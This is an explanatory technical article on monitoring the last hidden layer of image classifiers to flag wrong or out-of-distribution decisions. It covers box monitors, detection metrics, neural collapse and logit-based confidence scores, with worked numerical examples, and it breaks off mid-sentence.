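# Monitoring the last hidden layer of a neural network to detect problematic decisions

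## From input to decision: what the last layers compute and what a monitor checks

Monitoring the last hidden layer is a way to check a neural network's decisions while it is in use. A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into a decision, such as "car", through a series of layers of arithmetic, and the last hidden layer is the one that feeds the output. Before the network goes into service, a separate program, the monitor, records how that layer responds to the training data, the labelled examples from which the network learned. In service, the monitor compares the layer's response to each new input with this record and gives a warning when the response is different.

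An early version of the idea came from work on automated driving. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) proposed recording which neurons are on or off in the close-to-output layers (the last hidden layer and the few just before it). Their first example is a network that classifies a scooter as a car.

### The last layers

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. The first layer receives the pixel values of the image. The unit that produces a single number is a neuron, and the number it produces for one input is its activation. In the basic design a neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

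ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and its bias, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the neuron is on for some inputs and off for others. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The weights and biases stay fixed after training.

The layer that delivers the answer is the output layer, and all the layers before it are hidden layers. The last hidden layer (many papers call it the penultimate layer) is therefore the final stop before the answer. Its activations form a list, or vector, h. The output layer of a classifier computes

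z = Wh + b

where W holds one row of weights for each class and b holds one bias for each class. The results z are the logits, one raw score per class. They can be negative, since no ReLU follows. The decision is the class with the highest logit.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier into a feature extractor that outputs h and a classification layer that turns h into logits. The classification layer receives only h, so two images that produce the same h get the same logits, however different they look to a person.

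In a working network, h has many entries. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, h consists of 2,048 pooled features that feed into a single linear layer, according to the documentation from Hugging Face, a company that distributes models. With the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark, W contains a little over two million weights.

One more step turns the logits into numbers that look like probabilities. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

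softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, and the largest is the softmax confidence. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so it never changes the decision. It depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit does not change the confidence.

### A network small enough to follow by hand

Suppose a network has two classes, car and truck, and a last hidden layer of four ReLU neurons. There are no biases. The weights from the four neurons to the car logit are (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1), and those to the truck logit are (−0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.2). The record from training holds the activations for three cars, though a real record would hold thousands. The network then receives two new inputs, a car (A) and a scooter (B).

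| Input | Activations h | Car logit | Truck logit | Softmax confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training car 1 | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.982 | car |
| Training car 2 | (1.6, 0, 1.2, 0) | 3.0 | −0.2 | 0.961 | car |
| Training car 3 | (2.4, 0, 0.8, 0) | 4.0 | −0.8 | 0.992 | car |
| A, a car | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.982 | car |
| B, a scooter | (2.6, 0, 0, 0.2) | 3.7 | −1.26 | 0.993 | car |

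For input A, the car logit is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 and the truck logit is −0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. For input B, the car logit is 1.5 × 2.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 3.7 and the truck logit is −0.5 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = −1.26. The gap of 4.96 gives a confidence of 0.993. The wrong decision, on input B, has higher confidence than the decision on input A or on any of the three training cars.

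The scooter, input B, produces an unusual pattern in h, but this is not visible in the single confidence value computed from the four activations. Each unit of activation in neuron 1 adds 2 to the car logit's lead over the truck logit, and the scooter activates this neuron more strongly than any recorded car did. Neuron 3 was on for every recorded car and is off for the scooter, but it has the same weight, 0.5, toward both classes, so its inactivity lowers both logits equally and leaves the confidence unchanged. Neuron 4 was off for every recorded car and is on for the scooter, but its small activation reduces the car logit's lead by only 0.24.

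### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor accepts or rejects each decision of a network in operation. Most monitors compute a score for the input and compare it with a threshold. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that the system accepts the classifier's output if the confidence score g(x) is at least the threshold τ, and filters it out otherwise. The function g can be almost anything, from the softmax confidence to a measure of how far h lies from the training record.

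The response to a rejection depends on the application. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists three options: ask a human, steer toward a safe state, or give no answer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), adds others, such as switching to a backup sensor or to a simpler controller that does not rely on the suspect network. Each option has drawbacks. Handing control back to a driver is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, as the survey points out, and emergency braking may be dangerous on a highway.

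A monitor that needs several images to compute its score also leaves a car less distance to brake. At ten images a second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers nearly three metres between images.

Older kinds of safety monitor can often measure what they guard. To keep a factory robot from hitting people, for example, a monitor can compare the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor for a perception network has no such measurement. The network itself has to find out whether there is a pedestrian in the image, and in operation nobody supplies the right answer. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) explains that a monitor therefore cannot directly observe the errors of an object detector, a network that names and locates objects. Such a network can miss an object,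 report one that does not exist, name it wrongly or get its size wrong.

A monitor must therefore rely on indirect evidence. It can compare the network's answer with a second sensor, or with what physics and general knowledge of the scene allow. It can check successive images against each other, since a real truck does not vanish for a tenth of a second. Or it can examine how the network reached its decision. Cheng and colleagues note that this last approach is specific to neural networks, while the others work for any vision software. Monitors of the last hidden layer examine the decision in this way. They measure how closely h resembles the training record, so treating a poor match as a sign of a wrong decision is an inference. An unusual h may still lead to the right class, and a usual one may lead to the wrong class.

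### Three kinds of problem

"Problematic decision" covers several situations that call for different things from a monitor. Jaeger and colleagues separate three sources of error in image classification.

**An error on an ordinary input** occurs when the network misclassifies an image from the same source as its training data (an in-distribution image). The image may not contain enough evidence to determine the class, or the network may have learned the class badly. An example would be if the invented network classified a boxy car as a truck.

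**A novel class.** The image shows a kind of thing that the network was never trained to name, such as the scooter or, in an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training data had no category for dogs. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot label such an image correctly. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not prepare it to notice the problem either. Training a network only to tell cars from trucks does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both, so it may classify the dog as a truck with high confidence.

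In **covariate shift**, a familiar object appears under changed conditions. Fog, snow, darkness or a failing sensor alters the image of a car, but "car" is still the right answer. Jaeger and colleagues also include unseen varieties of a known class, such as a breed of animal missing from the training data, whereas Ferreira and colleagues put overturned trucks and pedestrians in winter clothes in a separate category, reasoning that cleaning the image will not help with them.

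Both novel classes and changed conditions produce out-of-distribution inputs, ones that do not come from the source of the training data. A network's decision is wrong for any input from a novel class, but it can still be right under changed conditions. Much of the research has nevertheless treated "out-of-distribution" and "wrong" as the same thing. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector to find the runway in synthetic images of a landing approach, then corrupted 2,212 test images in various ways. By their strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images before any corruption. In the heaviest artificial fog it failed on 29.3%, so it still handled about seven foggy images in ten correctly. With the heaviest random noise it failed on 81.6%.

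One of the monitors in that experiment ignored the network and checked only simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the number of edges. In the heaviest fog, it rejected about 95% of the images. It detected fog very well and caught nearly all of the network's errors, but it also rejected about 94% of the network's correct answers.

A monitor's score depends on which label the evaluator checks it against. Jaeger and colleagues distinguish a failure label, which marks whether the decision was wrong, from an outlier label, which marks whether the input came from outside the training distribution. They object that many papers claim to detect failures but test against outliers. Under the outlier label, accepting an ordinary image that the network got wrong counts as a success for the monitor. Dario and colleagues also favor the failure label for any monitor that reads a network's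 internal layers, because activations reflect both the input and the network's handling of it, and an abnormal activation doesn't show which is at fault. The failure label makes sense for evaluating a finished system, but separate results on each of the three problems are more useful for understanding a monitor than one pooled figure, because a method can detect novel classes well and ordinary errors poorly.

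### Measuring a monitor

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it rejects. The detection rate is only informative alongside the false alarm rate, since a monitor that rejects everything has a perfect detection rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that the monitor's accuracy is a poor substitute for these rates, because if a network is right 98 times in 100, a monitor that never gives a warning is also right 98 times in 100.

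A monitor that gives each image a strangeness score might be tested on 20 ordinary images, all correctly classified, and 10 images of scooters. Eighteen of the ordinary images score below 3, one scores 5 and one scores 6. Three scooters score 4, and the other seven score above 7. With a threshold of 5.5, the monitor catches seven of the ten scooters, a detection rate of 70%, and raises one false alarm on the 20 ordinary images, a false alarm rate of 5%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all ten scooters but doubles the false alarm rate to 10%.

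Each threshold gives a different detection rate and false alarm rate, so researchers usually report a summary across all thresholds. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the threshold moves. AUROC equals the chance that a random bad case scores as stranger than a random good one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the example, the 10 scooters and 20 ordinary images form 10 × 20 = 200 pairs. The seven high-scoring scooters outrank all 20 ordinary images (140 pairs) and the other three outrank 18 each (54 pairs), so the AUROC is 194/200 = 0.97.

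FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the monitor accepts at a single threshold, the one where it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Here that means accepting 19 of the 20 ordinary images, which puts the threshold between 5 and 6. The monitor then also accepts three in ten scooters, so its FPR95 is 0.30, even though its AUROC of 0.97 is close to the maximum of 1.

The false positive rate (FPR) causes confusion because researchers define "positive" in two ways. In research on out-of-distribution detection, a positive is an ordinary input that the detector accepts, so a false positive is an out-of-distribution input that it wrongly accepts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses this definition when it reports cutting the FPR from 34.7% to 4.3%. Ferreira and colleagues, who write for safety engineers, call a rejected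 bad input a positive, so their false positive is a false alarm, in which the monitor rejects a good input.

Either way, the figures are reliable only if the test images are sorted correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of the out-of-distribution test sets commonly used for ImageNet classifiers. In Places, a popular set, 59.5% of the images they could judge contained an object from an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly accepted those images got a lower score.

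## Why the last hidden layer is chosen, and the class structure found there

A monitor could read any layer of a network, but the early designs of 2018 and 2019 both read layers close to the output. Their designers gave several reasons, some of which follow directly from the network's arithmetic. The most important reason is an assumption that inputs of the same class produce similar activations near the output. Later research on how trained networks arrange their classes offers a way to check this assumption. It holds very well for the training images of easy tasks, but less well for hard tasks and for images outside the training set.

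### The reasons for the choice

Cheng and colleagues picked these layers because the neurons there "in general represent high-level features", such as a wheel or a windscreen, rather than low-level ones, such as an edge or a patch of colour. If each neuron responds to a high-level feature, then a list of which neurons are on is also a list of the features that the network found in the image. When the network classifies an image as a car but the list is unusual for a car, the decision should be checked. Cheng and colleagues took this view of neurons from earlier work on interpreting networks and did not test it on their own networks. Training does not force a neuron to respond to one nameable thing, but a monitor can work without that as long as the inputs of a class produce a regular pattern.

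*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) states this weaker requirement as a numbered assumption: two images of the same class should give similar activations in the layers near the end, and two images of different classes should not. For each class, the monitor records each neuron's lowest and highest values, and these ranges together form a box. The method allows for exceptions to the assumption, because the activation vectors of one class often fall into separate regions, as cars might if front views gathered in one place and side views in another. It first sorts the vectors into clusters and then draws a box around each cluster. The paper describes this step as optional but reports that it could make the monitor substantially more precise.

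A more technical reason concerns the choice of neurons. Cheng and colleagues store their patterns in a data structure that copes with about 200 neurons at most, so on a wide layer they can watch only some of them. They keep the neurons that most affect the logit of the class in question, and they measure this effect by the derivative, the rate at which the logit changes as the neuron's activation changes. For the last hidden layer, the logit of class c is

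z_c = Σᵢ w_cᵢ hᵢ + b_c, so ∂z_c/∂hᵢ = w_cᵢ

The derivative of the logit for class c with respect to neuron i in the last hidden layer is the weight from i to c, so it is the same for every input and can be read from the weight matrix. A neuron in an earlier layer affects the logit through other ReLU neurons, so it may matter a great deal for one image and hardly at all for another, when those neurons are off.

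Cheng and colleagues used this rule on a traffic-sign classifier to keep a quarter of the 84 neurons in its last hidden layer. The rule finds the neurons that matter most to the decision, but these are not always the ones that reveal a strange input. In the invented car-and-truck network, the weights to the car logit are 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. A monitor that kept a quarter of the neurons would watch only neuron 1, which was on for every recorded car and also for the scooter, so it would accept the scooter. A monitor that kept half would also watch neuron 4, which was off for every recorded car but on for the scooter, so it would give a warning.

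The last hidden layer is also small. The box monitor stores two numbers per neuron, so each box for the 2,048 features of ResNet-50 takes 4,096 numbers, and one box for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes takes about 4.1 million in total. A block of layers in the first half of the same network outputs 401,408 numbers (512 at each position in a 28 × 28 grid), so the boxes there would take about 800 million. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, ran into this problem with Inception v3, another image classifier. Its first few layers output a few million numbers, and a single linear classifier trained on them took up more storage than the whole network.

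Pooling is a simple way around this problem. Alain and Bengio pooled each of the 512 channels over the whole grid in ResNet-50, which leaves 512 numbers, fewer than the last hidden layer has. Pooling discards where in the image a feature appeared, but the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 also consists of pooled features. Size is therefore a good reason to avoid early layers in raw form, but only a weak one once they are pooled.

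Finally, the decision depends on the input only through the last hidden layer. Information theory puts this in terms of mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is computed from X, and Z is computed from Y alone, the data processing inequality holds:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

If X is the image, Y the activations h and Z the logits, then h carries at least as much information about the image as the logits do. In ResNet-50 it can carry much more, because the output layer turns 2,048 numbers into 1,000, leaving at least 1,048 independent directions in which h can move without changing any logit. A monitor of h can detect movement in these directions that a monitor of the softmax confidence would miss.

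The inequality also applies to the earlier layers, which is a reason against choosing h. An earlier layer carries at least as much information about the image as h does, so a detail that would reveal a strange input may be lost before h. Although h contains everything the decision is based on, it may lack information needed to judge whether the decision is right.

### How classes separate with depth

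If inputs of the same class produce similar activations near the output, classes should become easier to tell apart from layer to layer. Alain and Bengio tested this with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict one property from a layer's activations. Each of their probes was a linear classifier of the same form as an output layer, softmax(Wh + b), and predicted the class of the image from the activations at one depth. The probes did not influence the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers placed at many different points.

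On a trained ResNet-50, the probes made these errors on ImageNet validation images:

| Where the probe reads | Channels | Share of images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 4 | 512 | 0.87 |
| Block 7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| Block 13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| Block 16 (the final one) | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error fell at every block except one, where it rose by 0.01. Part of the fall may come from the number of channels, since a wider layer gives a probe more features to use. But the error also fell where the width stayed the same, from 0.77 to 0.51 across the blocks with 1,024 channels and from 0.41 to 0.31 across those with 2,048.

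Deeper layers cannot contain more information than earlier ones, but they are better for classification because the layers convert information about the class into a form that a linear classifier can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with two versions of a photograph of a lion, one as a page of computer code and one as a picture. The code contains more information, but a person can recognize the lion in time to run only from the picture. The network's own linear classifier takes the last hidden layer as its input, so training directly pushes only that layer to make the classes linearly separable, and any separation in earlier layers is a by-product.

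Other measurements show the same general trend. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) used a score that compares the spread within classes with the distance between them, and found that class separation improved steadily with depth, at least on simple datasets such as handwritten digits. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) found higher separability in the layers closer to the output.

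Parker (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found that almost all of the reduction in spread within classes took place in the shallower layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth. On this evidence, the similarity within classes that Henzinger and colleagues assume develops fairly early in the network, while the separation they assume between classes keeps growing until the end.

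The advantage of the last hidden layer also depends on how difficult the task is. Parker found that simple datasets needed only the shallower layers, whereas hard ones needed the whole network. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) measured how well images could be classified by the nearest class mean at each layer. Networks trained with some deliberately wrong labels tended to need more layers before this rule worked. According to the *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, a model from the University of Basel, noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers contribute equally to separating the classes or whether the deep or the shallow ones contribute more. Several of the layers nearest the output may therefore separate the classes about equally well on an easy task, while the last hidden layer has a clearer advantage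 on a hard one.

### Neural collapse

A probe shows whether a flat boundary can separate the classes, but not how the classes are arranged. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that the arrangement in the last hidden layer tends toward the same geometric figure, whatever the images show. They named this tendency neural collapse.

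The class structure appears late in training. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which can keep falling after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the network can still become more confident. Papyan and colleagues call this period the terminal phase of training. As this phase continues, four things happen to the last hidden layer and the output weights.

All classes have the same number of training images. Let h_{i,c} be the activation vector of training image i of class c. The class mean μ_c is the average of these vectors over class c, and the global mean μ_G is the average over all training images. The centred class mean m_c = μ_c − μ_G gives the direction and distance from the global mean to the class mean.

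Variation within each class shrinks toward zero. The within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how the vectors scatter around their class means, vanishes:

Σ_W = average over i and c of (h_{i,c} − μ_c)(h_{i,c} − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

In other words, every training image of a car ends up with nearly the same activations as every other training image of a car.

The class means become equally long and equally far apart. For any two different classes c and c′, with C classes in total,

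‖m_c‖ − ‖m_c′‖ → 0 and cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C − 1)

Mathematicians call the resulting figure a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes it is an equilateral triangle around the global mean, and with four it is a regular tetrahedron.

The output weights align with the class means. If M is the matrix whose columns are the centred class means, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, then

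Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0

so the row of weights for "car" points in the same direction as the centred mean of the cars.

The decision becomes "nearest class mean". The class with the highest logit is also the class whose mean lies closest to h:

argmax_c (w_c · h + b_c) → argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖

The value −1/(C − 1) follows from a short calculation. The centred class means add up to zero, because the global mean is their common centre. Suppose that they all have length R and that every pair has the same cosine ρ. The squared length of their sum consists of C terms of R², one for each vector with itself, and C(C − 1) terms of R²ρ, one for each ordered pair of different vectors:

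0 = CR² + C(C − 1)R²ρ, so ρ = −1/(C − 1)

No arrangement of equally long vectors can have a lower average cosine, since the squared length of a sum cannot be negative. Neural collapse therefore spreads the classes as widely as possible. The squared distance between two class means is 2R²(1 − ρ), which gives the last column of this table:

| Number of classes C | Cosine −1/(C − 1) | Angle between centred means | Distance between means |
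|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° | 2R |
| 10 | −1/9 ≈ −0.111 | 96.4° | 1.491R |
| 1,000 | −1/999 ≈ −0.001 | 90.06° | 1.415R |

If there are only two classes, their means lie on opposite sides of the global mean. With 1,000 classes, the class means, measured from the global mean, are almost at right angles to each other.

The nearest-mean rule follows from the other properties. The squared distance from h to a class mean expands to

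‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ_G‖² − 2 m_c · (h − μ_G) + ‖m_c‖²

Only the middle term differs between classes, because the first does not depend on the class and the centred means in the last are all equally long. The nearest mean is therefore the one with the largest m_c · (h − μ_G). When the weights are proportional to the centred means and the biases account for the global mean, the classes have the same order by logit as by this product. Papyan and colleagues proved that two standard kinds of optimal linear classifier have both the aligned weights and the nearest-mean rule if the variation within classes has vanished and the class means are equally spaced.

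### How far real networks collapse

Papyan and colleagues measured the four properties in three families of image classifier, VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, on seven standard datasets. They trained 480 networks, trying many learning rates for each combination of network and dataset. For each combination, they kept the one with the lowest final test error. The numbers in the network names below are approximate layer counts.

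| Dataset | Content | Networks | Final test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | VGG11, ResNet18, DenseNet40 | 99.6, 99.7, 99.7 |
| SVHN | House numbers | VGG11, ResNet18, DenseNet40 | 94.5, 95.7, 95.9 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | VGG11, ResNet18, DenseNet250 | 93.3, 93.6, 94.4 |
| CIFAR10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | VGG13, ResNet18, DenseNet40 | 88.7, 89.4, 91.2 |
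| CIFAR100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | VGG13, ResNet50, DenseNet250 | 63.9, 66.2, 76.6 |
| STL10 | Larger photographs, 10 classes | VGG13, ResNet50, DenseNet250 | 68.0, 70.2, 70.8 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet201 | 50.1, 64.5, 62.4 |

In general, the networks moved toward the collapsed arrangement as training went on, but the training conditions favoured it. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing well after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of cropping, flipping or otherwise altering training images to add variety. For ImageNet, they used only 600 images per class, about half the full training set.

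A class's vectors can move toward a single point without reaching it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, compare the typical distance of a class's vectors from their mean with the length of the mean itself. On MNIST the ratio was about 0.00075, so each digit's vectors had collapsed almost to a point. On ImageNet it was about 0.33, so the typical vector lay a third of the mean's length away from the mean. They note the same contrast in the original measurements, where the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, was around 0.0001 for MNIST and still above 1 for the hardest ImageNet case.

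Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and to ordinary training practice. Engineers usually stop training when accuracy on held-out images stops improving, before the long terminal phase is complete, and data augmentation keeps adding variation within each class. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) supports the point about training length. It tracked the variation within classes during standard training runs, for a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and the language model BERT on two text datasets, and found no strong evidence of collapse on any dataset.

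The size of the layer is another limit, because spacing C classes equally requires at least C − 1 dimensions. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026), which builds on neural collapse to detect out-of-distribution inputs, notes that the last hidden layer of the image classifier ViT-B has only 768 dimensions, fewer than the 999 needed to space the 1,000 ImageNet classes equally. The shortfall is far larger in language tasks, where each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is a separate class. A translation network may choose among some 30,000 tokens with a last hidden layer of 512 neurons.

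A partly collapsed layer is still useful to a monitor, since classes can be compact without being points. Zhu and colleagues found that hard classes, which the network often gets wrong, have more widely scattered activations than easy ones. For example, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 100% accurate on one class and only 16% accurate on another. If a monitor allows the same distance from the mean for every class, it will tend to reject more of the correct decisions in the scattered classes.

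### What the structure keeps and what it erases

A fully collapsed layer keeps only the class of each training image. Differences within a class disappear, so the layer no longer distinguishes a red car from a blue one, or a front view from a side view. Resemblances between classes disappear too, because the class means are equally spaced. The mean for cars is as far from the mean for trucks as from the mean for dogs, even though cars look more like trucks.

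In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) give an example of the first kind of loss. Suppose a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five, animals and objects, and maps all the images in each group to a single point. The original kind could then be recovered with at most 20% accuracy, because each point stands for five kinds. In a related experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of image grouped in this way, saved copies of it at different stages and retrained each copy to name all eight. The more collapsed copies reached lower accuracy.

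Some common training methods produce a similar structure. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) studied one of them, label smoothing, a year before the discovery of neural collapse. In ordinary training, the target probability is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a small share α of the probability from the correct class and divides it equally among all K classes, so the target becomes 1 − α + α/K for the correct class and α/K for every other class. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

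Equal targets for the wrong classes lead to equal distances in the last hidden layer. The squared distance from h to the weight vector of class k is

‖h − w_k‖² = ‖h‖² − 2 w_k · h + ‖w_k‖²

The first term is the same for every class and the last is usually about the same, so the distance depends mainly on w_k · h, which is the logit without the bias. If all the wrong classes have the same logit, h lies at about the same distance from all their weight vectors.

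Müller and colleagues showed this by choosing three classes at a time and projecting the activations onto the plane through their three weight vectors. Each class formed a broad cluster without label smoothing, while label smoothing made the clusters of training images much tighter and placed them at the corners of a regular triangle. For ImageNet, they chose two breeds of poodle and a fish, the tench. Training without label smoothing left a gradual transition between the poodles and the tench, so one could have measured how much a given poodle resembled a tench, but label smoothing virtually erased this information.

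They also used 600 training images, half airplanes and half dogs, to estimate how much information the difference between the two logits retained about which image had gone in. The estimate would be log 600 (about 6.4) if the difference identified the exact image, and log 2 (about 0.7) if it identified only the class. It first rose during training and then declined, especially with label smoothing, until it was only slightly above log 2. Since this measurement concerns the logits, the last hidden layer may have retained more information.

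The loss affects knowledge distillation, in which a smaller "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". Those outputs are useful partly because they show which classes an image resembles. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained without label smoothing had a test error of 0.67%, and its student had an error of 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing had a lower error, 0.59%, but its student's error was higher, at 0.91%.

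Later studies found the same geometry but reached different conclusions about how much harm it does. *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility* (2022) also found tighter clusters and a loss of information about resemblances between classes in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) reports that label smoothing also moves the clusters of two similar classes further apart, making them easier to distinguish.

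A network's accuracy doesn't show how classes cluster in its last hidden layer. Inception-v4 classified 80.9% of ImageNet images correctly both with and without label smoothing, but the clusters looked quite different in the two versions. A monitoring threshold that suits one version may be wrong for the other, so engineers need to set it again whenever the training method changes.

### Training images and new images

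Neural collapse describes the training images, but a monitor is used on new ones. Hui and colleagues tested whether the collapse also occurs on new images. They trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five of the datasets Papyan and colleagues had used, leaving out CIFAR100 and ImageNet. Training continued until the training error was zero and the loss was close to zero. To measure collapse, they divided the average squared distance of the vectors from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean, so a value of zero means complete collapse.

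The ratio often fell close to zero on the training images, with exceptions on CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10, but it did not become negligible on the test images in any setting. Hui and colleagues also tried a looser definition of collapse, which lets a test image land on any of a few points, even the point of the wrong class. The test images of CIFAR10 did not collapse in this sense either. Müller and colleagues had noticed the same thing in 2019 on CIFAR100, where a cluster that was very tight for the training images spread out toward the centre for the validation images.

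More training data narrows the gap. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images became less scattered and the training images more so. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in a three-layer network, collapse in training and vanishing error on new data can occur together. The proof assumes that the classes are well separated to begin with, which is rarely true of street scenes.

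Papyan and colleagues checked the nearest-mean rule on test images and found that the network's decision agreed more and more often with the nearest class mean from training. This result is compatible with that of Hui and colleagues, because an image can be closer to the "car" mean than to any other and still be far from it. Agreement with the nearest mean also doesn't show that the decision is right. The VGG network that Papyan and colleagues tested misclassified about half of the ImageNet test images, and to the extent that the rule held, those images lay nearest to the mean of a wrong class.

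A monitor built from training images therefore records too narrow a range of activations. In the invented network, the three recorded cars have values between 1.6 and 2.4 on neuron 1 and between 0.8 and 1.2 on neuron 3. A new car with activations (1.7, 0, 1.1, 0) falls within both ranges, so a box monitor accepts it. If further training had collapsed the recorded cars to their class mean, (2, 0, 1, 0), both ranges would have shrunk to single values. The monitor would then reject the new car, even though the car is ordinary and the network classifies it correctly.

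The effect was large in the traffic-sign classifier of Cheng and colleagues, which correctly classified 99.98% of its training images and 96.73% of its validation images. When the monitor for stop signs required an exact match with a recorded pattern, it found no match for 32.92% of the validation images. Roughly nine in ten of these warnings were false alarms, because the network had classified the images correctly.

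The remedy is to build the record from the training images but choose how much deviation to allow using labelled images that the network did not train on. Cheng and colleagues do this with a validation set, loosening the match until a warning is likely to mean an error. However, a looser match also admits more of the strange inputs that land near a class. If every input landed exactly on a class mean, no threshold could separate cars from scooters that landed on the car mean. A monitor of this layer therefore depends on new inputs of known classes staying fairly close to their class and on strange inputs staying further away.

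## What the activations show about confidence

A monitor can judge a decision from the network's logits, without looking at the last hidden layer. Researchers have built several scores from the logits, and in the invented car-and-truck network all of them rate the scooter (input B) as more trustworthy than the ordinary car (input A). Several later methods use the activations, where the scooter stands out.

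### Scores computed from the logits

Ideally, softmax confidence would equal the chance that the decision is right. A classifier with this property is calibrated: of all the decisions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had become worse even as networks became more accurate. The simplest remedy it tested, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before softmax:

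confidence at temperature T = maxₖ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Dividing the logits by a temperature T above 1 shrinks the gaps between them and so lowers the confidence. To choose T, engineers run the trained network on labelled images that it did not train on and pick the value that minimizes the sum of −log p over these images, where p is the softmax output for the correct class. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes this procedure. The decisions stay the same because the division preserves the order of the logits.

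Better calibration does not necessarily make a better monitor. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, and dividing every gap by the same temperature T does not change which of two inputs has the larger gap. At T = 3, confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.791 for the car and from 0.993 to 0.839 for the scooter, so the scooter still has the higher confidence.

With more classes, temperature can change the ranking. When T is very large, the confidence is approximately

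1/C + (z_max − z̄)/(CT)

where C is the number of classes, z_max the largest logit and z̄ the average logit. A monitor at high temperature therefore ranks inputs by how far the largest logit stands above the average. ODIN, the method introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, uses temperature in this way. According to *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), follow-up studies traced much of ODIN's success to this return from softmax to the logits, which led researchers to try the largest logit itself as a score.

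Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses all the logits:

energy score = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In their terminology the energy is minus this quantity, so a familiar input should have low energy and a high energy score. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, and the score exceeds the largest logit by log C at most. It is close to the largest logit whenever one class dominates, as in both inputs here:

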